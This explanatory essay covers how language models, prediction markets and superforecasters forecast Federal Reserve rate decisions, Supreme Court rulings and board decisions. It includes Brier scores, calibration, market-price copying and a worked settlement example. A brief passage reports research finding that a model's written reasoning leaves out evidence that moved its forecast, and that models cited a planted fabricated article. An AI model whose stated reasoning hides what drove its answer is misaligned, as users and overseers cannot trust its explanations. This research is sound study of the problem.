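Suppose a litigant has a 60% chance of winning before one kind of panel and a 20% chance before another, and the two are equally likely. Until the court names the panel, the best forecast is 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Once the panel is known, the expected score falls to 0.20 on average. Late disclosure delays this improvement but doesn't prevent it. At the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally sit, late disclosure would have no effect.

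Unsigned opinions go further, because they deprive a model of training data about individual judges. At the other extreme, each judge writes a separate opinion, as in the early US Supreme Court and Britain's highest court. Stiglitz rules out unsigned orders that give no reasons, which would hide the law as well as the judges' individual views.

The most drastic step a court can take is to suppress dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single unsigned opinion in each case, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, doesn't allow dissents either. Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Stiglitz regards individual votes and opinions as perhaps the most important data for a model, and a model of a court that publishes no dissents would have to learn from outcomes alone.

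Stiglitz has not measured how much any of these practices reduces accuracy. The last two may also change the rulings, since judges who can't dissent publicly have to bargain differently. A court that adopted them could become less predictable for reasons unrelated to the model's data.

### New members and a new chair

A change of membership can make a model less accurate even when the institution publishes as much as before. Stiglitz's model, for example, learned that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor is critical of the side defending the lower court's ruling. If Sotomayor left the Court, the model could not use this pattern to predict Thomas's vote, and everything it had learned about her would no longer be useful.

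A new justice may make forecasts less accurate only for a short time. Justice Jackson joined the Court in 2022, so the model had only two terms of her votes to train on, compared with 14 terms for Thomas. It still predicted her votes in the 2024 term much better than his. Jackson often votes with the other liberal justices, whose earlier votes were already in the training data, so the model would presumably need more terms to predict a justice with unusual views.

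A new FOMC chair can change what the Committee publishes as well as who votes. Only one of the 12 voters was new in June 2026, because Warsh had replaced Stephen Miran, so a simulation that models each member separately would have replaced only one profile. But within six months the statement, the press conference, the calendar and the person who proposes the rate had all changed. Jerome Powell stayed on as a governor and kept his vote. A profile based on his eight years of speeches as chair would describe someone who spoke for the whole Committee, which he no longer does.

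### Would AI forecasters make institutions say less?

If software can extract a signal from every adjective within seconds, a careless word can do more harm, and officials may decide to use fewer words. This is conjecture, and the Federal Reserve's changes are not evidence for it. Warsh's stated reasons concern markets and the Committee's freedom to act, and investors studied the Fed's wording closely long before language models existed.

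There is some evidence that authorities react to prediction, sometimes by restricting it and sometimes by helping it. In 2019, before the current language models, French legislators barred people from reusing judges' names to analyze or predict how those judges behave. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., began naming its panels earlier in each case because it hoped that better predictions would lead more parties to settle. A central bank that wants investors to anticipate its moves has a similar reason to help forecasters, and might write more plainly if a widely used model misinterpreted its statements.

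Forecasts could also reduce the public record without any decision by the institution. Stiglitz argues that if parties trust a model, they will settle the cases it rates as clear. Courts would then write fewer opinions, and the model would have less to learn from. As its forecasts got worse, more parties would misjudge their chances and go to court again, so the process might correct itself. The nearest evidence is research cited by Stiglitz showing that state courts now rule on fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts. Scholars usually link such declines to private arbitration, so they show that the number of rulings can fall but not that forecasts would cause it.

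Chief Justice Roberts has raised the possibility that judges may come to follow the forecasts. At Rice University in March 2026, he said that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges did follow the forecasts, a model would look more accurate partly because they had read its forecast. Stiglitz treats this as a risk and gives no example of a judge following a forecast.

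## Do language models forecast better than markets and human crowds?

Investors study the same statements, minutes and speeches that researchers give to language models, and they trade on their conclusions. Their trades produce a public forecast of every rate decision, so a model is useful only if it beats or improves on that forecast. So far, the best AI systems have roughly matched markets on Federal Reserve decisions and the best human forecasters on questions in general. Some did so partly by using the market's odds.

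### Turning a price into a probability

Federal funds futures are contracts on the average overnight rate at which banks lend to each other during a calendar month. At the end of the month, a contract is worth 100 minus that average. If the December 2026 contract trades at 95.96, traders expect the rate to average 4.04%.

The FOMC meets on December 8–9, and a new rate would apply from December 10, which leaves 9 days at the old rate and 22 at the new one. Suppose the overnight rate is now 3.88%, inside the Committee's range of 3.75–4%. (This figure and the price are illustrative.) The expected average is 0.16 points above the current rate, but the change affects only 22 of the 31 days, so it must be larger than that:

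Expected change = 0.16 × 31/22 = 0.225 percentage points

If the Committee will either hold or raise by a quarter of a point, the chance of an increase is 0.225 / 0.25, or 90%.

CME, the exchange where these futures trade, publishes such odds through its FedWatch tool. EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026) reported those odds on October 31, three days after the Committee voted 10–2 to hold. EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026) reported that by the morning of December 4 the tool showed a 92.6% chance of a quarter-point increase, a 7.4% chance of a larger one, and no chance of a hold.

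The zero probably comes from FedWatch's method. Those odds imply an average increase of about 0.27 points, which FedWatch divided between the two nearest outcomes. A 5% chance of a hold, an 82.6% chance of a quarter point and a 12.4% chance of a half point would have given the same futures price. Small differences in the odds also mean little, because in the example above, an error of 0.01 points in the current overnight rate would shift the chance of an increase by almost six percentage points.

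Getting a probability from a prediction market takes less arithmetic. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents suggests a chance of about 40%. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from July 2025, when the top of the Committee's range was 4.5%. A contract that paid if the top was still above 4% after the December meeting cost 40 cents, and one that paid if it was above 4.25% cost 22 cents. These prices put the chance of exactly one quarter-point cut at 18%, the difference between them, and the chance of two or more cuts at 60%. The Committee made three cuts.

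A contract's price is only roughly a probability, because traders may overpay for a contract that pays off in bad times, much as people overpay for insurance. Diercks and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by prices with what happened. They found that the prices somewhat overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, but they found no clear distortion for interest rates.

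They also found that on the day before each FOMC meeting since 2022, the outcome Kalshi traders thought most likely was always the right one. Futures did slightly worse because of a single meeting in September 2024, when traders were torn between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. A language model can't beat Kalshi's record on the eve of a meeting, but it has more room to help several weeks or months ahead. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

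### What prices can hold that documents lack

A market price combines the judgment of many people who interpret the same information differently, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. Weather is a good test of how much this helps because no one has inside information about it. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices had errors about 10% lower than those of the best public forecast. The public forecast also moved towards the market's forecast about four times as much as the market moved towards it.

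A market's accuracy depends on enough people trading. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi beat every poll-based model in the presidential and Senate races it covered, but was less accurate for individual House districts, where little money changed hands. FOMC contracts trade heavily, but a contract on a technical Supreme Court case presumably would not, so its price would be a weaker benchmark.

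Prices can also reflect inside knowledge. Before the June 2022 meeting, the Committee had signaled a half-point increase, and Jerome Powell had said it was not actively considering three-quarters of a point. Two days before the meeting, the Wall Street Journal reported that policymakers would consider a larger increase, and the Committee then raised rates by three-quarters of a point. A program limited to official documents could not have used that report to update its forecast, as newspaper readers could.

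Confidential information has leaked from other meetings and cases too. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 over a 2012 conversation with an analyst about confidential FOMC discussions. In May 2022, Politico published a draft of the Supreme Court opinion that overturned *Roe v. Wade*, nearly two months before the ruling. A trader who learned something similar in private could bet on it and move the price without any change in the public record. The price alone wouldn't show whether the bet was based on knowledge or a rumor.

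### A forecast from official documents alone

*Monetary Policy Shocks* (Fernández-Fuertes, 2025) tests how much official documents reveal about each rate decision. The May 2026 version covers 272 decisions from 1996 to early 2026 and uses DeepSeek-V3.1, whose training data ended in July 2024.

For each decision, the program reads up to four documents in the order of their release: the previous meeting's statement, the Chair's press conference, the minutes, and the latest Beige Book. A separate agent summarizes each type of document. A forecasting agent then reads the summaries one at a time and updates its probabilities for each possible rate change, writing out its reasoning before it gives the numbers. The final probabilities yield an expected change, and the surprise is the gap between that and what the Committee did:

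Surprise = actual change − expected change

In July 2022, for instance, the forecast after the minutes was a 60% chance of a 75-basis-point increase and a 40% chance of a 50-point increase, for an expected increase of 65 points. After the Beige Book reported softer housing and consumer demand, the chance of a 75-point increase fell to 45% and the expected increase to 61.25 points. The Committee raised rates by 75 points, so the surprise was 13.75 points.

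The table shows how the expected change moved for two harder decisions, in basis points.

| After reading | June 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous statement | +57.5 | −2.5 |
| Press conference | +47.5 | −6.25 |
| Minutes | +47.5 | −7.5 |
| Beige Book | +49 | −8.75 |
| Actual change | +75 | −50 |
| Surprise | +26 | −41.25 |

In September 2024, each document moved the forecast towards a cut, but the final forecast was still far from the half-point cut that Kalshi traders favored just before the meeting.

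#### Comparison with market surprises

Economists usually measure a surprise by how far futures prices move in the half hour around the announcement. Fernández-Fuertes found that the text-based surprise accounts for 46.5% of the variation in rate changes, while the standard market-based ones account for 14.5% to 16.9%.

A surprise is the part of the decision that the forecast missed, so this doesn't show that the language model forecast better. The text forecast accounts for 54% of the variation, and the surprise accounts for the rest. The smaller market figures are consistent with traders having predicted more of the decision in advance. But traders had about two more weeks of information, so the comparison doesn't show that they read the documents better.

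The paper mainly aims to measure how unexpected rate changes affect the economy, and the larger surprise is not a flaw for that purpose. It helps to know exactly which documents the expectation came from. In the first version, from July 2025, Fernández-Fuertes left press conferences out of the documents, reported a share of 61.5%, and concluded that official communications had revealed over 60% of decisions weeks ahead. By the paper's own definition of a surprise, the figure suggests the opposite.

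#### Safeguards against hindsight

DeepSeek-V3.1's training data probably covered every decision before July 2024. The program therefore uses only documents from before each meeting, states the date in the prompt, and checks the output for references to later events. The forecasting agent receives summaries instead of the original texts. Fernández-Fuertes also ran the program on five families of models with different training cutoffs. For each family, answers varied between repeated runs about as much for meetings before the cutoff as for meetings after it.

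The comparison across cutoffs is a weak test, because a model can be consistent and wrong. A more direct test would compare the size of forecast errors before and after the cutoff, though only about 13 meetings in the sample came after July 2024. The June 2022 forecast is better evidence, because it moved away from 75 basis points after the press conference even though the model's training data almost certainly included the Committee's decision to raise rates by that amount.

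About 30 of the 272 decisions came outside the regular schedule, which creates a problem that none of the safeguards address. Nobody in February 2020 knew that the Committee would make a decision on March 3, so asking for a forecast for that date hints that something happened. An optional version of the program, which also reads financial news from the two weeks before each decision, predicted a cut of 49 basis points for that date, and the Committee cut by 50. The news did report falling bond yields and fears about the virus, but hindsight may have helped too.

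Across meetings since 2004, adding the news roughly halved the average error. But one of the agents that read the news collects market odds and the forecasts of large banks, so some of the gain may come from the market's own forecast.

### Where general AI forecasting stands

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known public comparison of AI and human forecasters. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI describes two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while dataset questions are generated by software from databases of figures such as economic statistics and stock prices. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

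The gap between language models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's latest report was titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI about 41% of the time. The institute says its results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

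Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much the overall scores mean. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better. The company argues that dataset questions favor AI because they come with long historical records and resolve quickly. It has an interest in the answer, but the distinction matters here because a question about the next rate decision or ruling is closer to a market question than to a forecast of a statistical series.

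Market prices are harder to beat than human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026. The benchmark shows them the current price on market questions. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than that price. None beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though the superforecasters and one Cassi system came close.

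Studies that withhold the market price from the models also find that markets do better. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Their forecasts were substantially less accurate than the market's, even when Douven used the market price on each model's training cutoff date. The models had no search tools, and the newest had a training cutoff of August 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models that can search.

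There is little evidence on this question for bodies that deliberate in private, such as central banks and courts. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards, controlling for the model's training cutoff. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the AI matched the market. For the Supreme Court, the closest comparison is with the FantasySCOTUS crowd, which Stiglitz's model roughly matched in the 2024 term.

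### The copying problem

A model can match the market by repeating the market price, without understanding anything. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The AI system in the Financial Times test also reported relying heavily on market-based information for its April 2026 forecast. Its tie with the market is therefore weak evidence that it can read the Committee's documents.

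Most of the forecasters that Dominus examined would have scored better by copying the market price. When a model departs from that price, its forecast evidently gets worse more often than it gets better.

Even when the price is left out of the prompt, a model that can search the web can find articles reporting the market's odds and commentary by people who have seen them. Supreme Court forecasts have a similar problem, because reporters usually describe which side seemed to be winning after oral argument. A model that mostly copies other forecasts is little use to anyone who needs one where no market exists.

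### Testing whether a model adds anything

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose a score that gives copiers no credit. They subtract the model's Brier score from the market's on the same questions:

Alpha = market's Brier score − model's Brier score

If the market gives an event a 60% chance, the model gives it 80%, and the event happens, the market's score is 0.16 and the model's is 0.04, so alpha is the difference, 0.12. A model that repeats the market price has an alpha of 0.

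This score can miss a useful model, though. A forecaster who is worse than the market overall may still know something that the market doesn't. To find out, mix the two forecasts:

Combined forecast = price + w × (model − price)

The weight w says how far to move from the price towards the model. The value that gives the lowest Brier score on a set of decisions is:

w = Σ (model − price)(outcome − price) / Σ (model − price)²

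The weight is positive if the model's forecast tends to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the model copies the price exactly, the weight has no effect. The table applies a weight of one third to four invented rate decisions.

| Decision | Price | Model | Combined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 80% | Increase |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 23% | Hold |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 47% | Increase |
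| 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% | Hold |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.117 | |

The model does worse than the market, but combining their forecasts does better than either alone. In a real test, the researcher would have to choose the weight using earlier decisions and apply it to later ones, because a weight chosen after the outcomes are known will always appear to help at least a little.

Fernández-Fuertes ran a version of this test with bond yields instead of market odds. The table shows how much of the variation in rate changes each set of inputs explains.

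| Inputs | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Previous rate change | 37.2% |
| Text forecast | 53.9% |
| One-year and two-year yields, relative to the current rate | 64.5% |
| Yields and previous rate change | 67.4% |
| Yields, previous rate change and text forecast | 69.4% |

The text forecast added a statistically significant two percentage points. This is the best evidence here that a language model can extract information from FOMC documents that market prices lack. However, the equation was fitted to all the decisions at once, and most of them fell within the model's training period. One-year and two-year yields also reflect many future meetings, so they measure expectations for the next decision less precisely than futures or Kalshi prices do. A stricter test would use the market's odds for each meeting on the day the Beige Book came out, when the text forecast was complete.

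Trading profits are an imperfect measure of forecasting skill because they also depend on the timing and size of the bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while their average loss on Polymarket, another prediction market, was only about 1%. A profit can also depend on a single event. In the study of political markets, bets against Kalshi that followed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight on which party would control the House earned 32 cents per dollar, but every daily bet depended on the same result.

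Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 Brier points over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. The FOMC would take more than 40 years to make 350 decisions. The Supreme Court would take about six years, but the comparison would work only if enough people traded on every case to give a meaningful price.

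## When should a forecast of a closed decision be trusted?

A lawyer who has to advise a client this month can't wait for 350 resolved questions to test a forecasting tool. The lawyer usually has only a probability, a few paragraphs of reasoning, and the seller's word that the tool is accurate. Five things help show how much weight that probability deserves: whether the forecaster recorded its forecasts in advance, which simple rule it beats, what it could read, how many decisions its record covers, and whether its confident forecasts come true more often than its less confident ones.

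### Checking a forecaster's record

A record of forecasts made in advance is most useful when it is complete, so the forecasts that The Economist's SCOTUSbot makes for selected cases can't show how accurate it is over a whole term. With little effort, a law firm can keep a complete record by getting a probability from its tool for every pending case, writing each one down with the date, and scoring them all. If the seller offers only a backtest, the firm should ask for the results on decisions made after the model's release.

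The simple rule a forecast has to beat depends on the body. For an ordinary appeal, it is how often that court upholds rulings of the same kind. Models can beat such a rule by only a small margin. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from mid-2025, after most of the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Using the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" as the probability for every question scored about 0.216. The models date from 2025 and couldn't search, so current systems should do better. But the newer Claude versions did no better than the older ones, so a user can't assume that an upgrade will improve a tool's forecasts.

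A forecasting tool's score may depend mostly on the information it was given. ForecastBench ran its own models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus reports that the typical run scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most lawsuits have no market price, so a lawyer should discount a track record that depended on one. Rerunning a forecast with one document missing is also useful. If the probability doesn't change when the main brief is removed, the tool is probably basing its forecast on the type of case.

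Checking whether a tool's probabilities are accurate takes more past decisions than most users would guess. Suppose a tool gave one side a 70% chance of winning in each of 20 decided cases. If that figure is accurate, about 14 of those cases should have been wins. But if the true win rate were only 55%, there would still be 14 or more wins about 13% of the time, and if it were 70%, there would be 11 or fewer about 11% of the time. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes roughly 80 forecasts near 70%, which is more cases than the Supreme Court decides after argument in a term.

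### Does higher confidence mean a better forecast?

A model's stated probabilities can be useful if they are well calibrated, or even if they only rank its better forecasts above its worse ones. Recent studies find useful ranking more often than good calibration.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving open problems in mathematics and then try 87 of them. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a small model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, trained to answer questions about future events with a name or short phrase. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave three models pretend money to bet on whether six other models would answer math and logic questions correctly. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions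 forecast football matches and rated their own confidence.

| Study | Confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | 62% on average | 10% |
| Sarfati and colleagues | 93% | 70% |
| Sarfati and colleagues | 75% | 44% |
| Todasco | Largest bets | 99% |
| Todasco | Smallest bets | 74% |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | Highest group | 73% |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | Lowest group | 50% |

The mathematics model was very overconfident. Its Brier score was 0.35, much worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by estimating 10% for every problem. Its estimates were still informative, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The football probabilities showed no consistent bias, but they were averages over seven model versions, and averaging tends to make extreme probabilities more moderate. Todasco's large bets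 were probably on easy questions, since four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

None of these tasks involved a court or a committee. The closest evidence comes from the Supreme Court model, which was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident, though only over one term. For other tools, a user with a long enough record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct their probabilities. If forecasts of around 90% have come true 70% of the time, the next 90% forecast should count as 70%.

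### Why a good explanation doesn't raise a 70% chance

Suppose a tool's logged 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. When the public record doesn't settle how a vote will go, such a forecast may be the best that anyone without inside knowledge can make, but it will still be wrong three times in ten. A single result is therefore a poor reason to rely on the tool or to drop it.

A persuasive rationale is no reason to trust the forecast more. The tool wrote one for all ten cases, including the three it got wrong, and based each on the same information it used to produce the probability. A reader who raises the probability from 70% to 85% because the reasoning is convincing counts that information twice.

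The reasoning may not have shaped the forecast much. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of the same model answer without writing out any reasoning. Its confidence barely changed, and its answer stayed the same on about two thirds of the questions. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only about two percentage points and corrected about 4% of the answers that were wrong without it.

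A model's written explanation can also leave out evidence that affected its forecast. The researchers removed news articles from the smaller model's prompt one at a time. When this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the written reasoning changed no more than it usually varies in 23% of cases. They also planted a fabricated, misleading article in each prompt, and on 81% of the questions the model cited it and shifted its forecast. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may gain more from reasoning.

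Explanations are still worth reading for mistakes. A lawyer who notices that the tool relied on an overruled precedent has a good reason to adjust its forecast.

There is less evidence on how people use such numbers. Li and colleagues warn that users trust precise-looking probabilities more than they should, but they didn't test this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 US residents gave their beliefs before and after seeing an AI recommendation of "over 21" or "under 21", evidently about a person's age. On average, their beliefs moved only weakly towards it. Judging ages is very different from judging lawsuits, but the result suggests that people can also give a useful forecast too little weight. People's own estimates are often poor. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers tend to be overconfident about their cases and that parties who reject settlement offers frequently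 do worse at trial.

### A settlement offer, worked through

A small firm has won $1 million at trial, and the other side has appealed. The firm gets the money if the appeals court upholds the award and nothing if it reverses. Defending the appeal will cost the firm $50,000 either way. A forecasting tool puts the firm's chance of winning at 70%, and the other side offers $600,000 to settle.

Break-even offer = chance of winning × award − cost of continuing

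At a 70% chance, the break-even offer is 0.70 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $650,000, so the firm should refuse. If the true chance is 55%, the break-even offer is $500,000 and the firm should accept.

| | True chance 70% | True chance 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even offer | $650,000 | $500,000 |
| Better answer to $600,000 | Refuse | Accept |
| Average loss from the wrong answer | $50,000 | $100,000 |

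The firm only needs to know whether its chance of winning is above 65%, the level at which $600,000 is a fair price. An error of six points, about the average for the Supreme Court model's vote probabilities, could put the tool's estimate on the wrong side of that level. Suppose the firm thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 55% or 70%. The average is 62.5%, so it should take the $600,000, even though the tool's estimate is above 65%. A firm that would go bankrupt without the award should accept even less.

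The other side can do the same calculation. If it also faces $50,000 in costs and believes the firm has a 55% chance of winning, it expects to lose $600,000 by continuing, so it won't offer more than that. A firm that believes its chance is 70% won't take less than $650,000, so the appeal goes ahead. If both sides trusted the same forecast, whatever it was, the most the other side would offer would be $100,000 more than the least the firm would accept. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Chen and Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes narrowed the gap between people's beliefs.

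When a case settles, nobody finds out how the court would have ruled, so the firm can't score that forecast. The scores in its log therefore cover only cases that didn't settle, and the tool's accuracy may be different for settled cases.

### The debate over predicting courts

Supporters of these forecasts compare them with the alternative, which for most clients is an optimistic lawyer. The civil lawsuit model of Lera and colleagues was nearly always right when it was very confident of a win or a loss. General forecasting systems have also become very good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a live contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands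 of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Supporters can also cite Stiglitz, who expects forecasts to make it easier to comply with the law.

One reply is that such results are weak evidence about any particular tool. A team of all 274 AI systems in Wilson's contest trailed the professionals by 12 points. The civil lawsuit model was seldom so confident, and its most confident forecasts probably included many that any competent lawyer would have got right. Supporters can fairly answer that the settlement calculation works with any calibrated probability.

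Sceptics think the forecasts mostly restate what lawyers already know. Stillwell and Harrington's finding about ideology supports this view. In the civil lawsuits, the five most influential inputs all measured how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. A lawyer who already expects the Court to reverse may learn nothing from a 70% forecast of reversal. On this view, lawyers should treat the forecast as one input among several and concentrate on what is specific to the case, such as a concession at oral argument.

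But overconfident people most need reminding of the base rate. Lera and colleagues also point out that lawyers already reason by comparing a case with similar earlier ones. A lawyer who follows the sceptics' advice and adjusts the tool's number is making a new forecast, and without a log of the adjusted numbers, nobody can tell whether the adjustments help.

The third position accepts that the forecasts are accurate but objects to their effects. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued it for the plaintiffs, doubted that a majority would overrule the earlier decision allowing segregation. A model trained on the Court's history would probably have forecast a loss. If such forecasts persuade parties to settle or give up, courts get fewer chances to reconsider old rulings. Stiglitz thinks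 most of the harm would come from minor cases, in which courts adapt the law a little at a time by explaining why an earlier ruling doesn't apply. A settlement produces no such explanation, and a forecast gives a probability but no legal reason that anyone can contest.

Good forecasts may also give an advantage to those who can pay for them. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) points out that large law firms are investing heavily in AI while courts have no comparable budget. Lawyers can also train models on decades of the justices' questions and opinions. Most advocates before the Court argue between five and twenty cases, and even Paul Clement, who has argued the most, has appeared only 124 times. Lawyers could therefore learn much more about the justices than the justices could learn about them.

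The main reply is that *Brown* went ahead despite Marshall's doubts. Groups that sue to change the law don't want a settlement payment, so a forecast that they have a 20% chance of winning may not deter them. Stiglitz accepts that the danger is slower change in the law, not an end to it. Parties also settled most of their disputes long before language models, and nobody has measured how many test cases forecasts have discouraged.

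The evidence is better for the first two positions than for the third, and it supports each of them for different kinds of forecast. Highly confident forecasts of ordinary lawsuits look useful now, while general-purpose models' forecasts of individual justices' votes have so far added little to what ideology already predicts. The third position could still be right, and would matter more as forecasts improved. But the harm it describes would fall mainly on future litigants, so it gives a lawyer little reason to withhold a good forecast from today's client.

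### Company boards and cabinets

Company boards and government cabinets also decide in private, but they publish much less than courts and central banks. Boards seldom release a vote count, and cabinet minutes usually stay closed for decades. Without individual votes, a model has little data on how each member behaves.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a legal AI tool is easiest to evaluate when there is a clear right answer and the relevant information is observable, and that overoptimism is more likely when these are missing. Board decisions can lack both. A board that discusses a sale of the company and drops the idea may announce nothing, so outsiders can't score a forecast of what it decided. To be checkable, a forecast has to name a public event and a date, for example that the company will announce a new chief executive by June 30.

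The advice to record forecasts in advance and compare them with a base rate still applies. A large sample is in some ways easier to get for company boards than for the Supreme Court. One board rarely replaces its chief executive, but there are thousands of listed companies, so a tool could build a long record on that question within a year or two. Cabinets don't provide a sample that large, because there are few comparable governments and each works by its own rules.

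One-off decisions are harder. Alexander says that researchers still need to learn how much worse AI systems do on other kinds of questions than on standard forecasting questions. One such kind is the conditional question, which asks what will happen if something else does. People who deal with boards often ask these. A bidder may want to know whether a board would accept $50 a share and whether it would accept $45. The bidder learns the board's answer only to the offer it makes, so the other forecast may never be scored.

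Private information also matters more in closed decisions. A director's promise to the founding family could decide a takeover vote without appearing in the company's filings. If a tool gives a 95% chance that the board will accept a bid but has not been tested on many similar bids, the usual success rate of such bids is probably a safer starting point.
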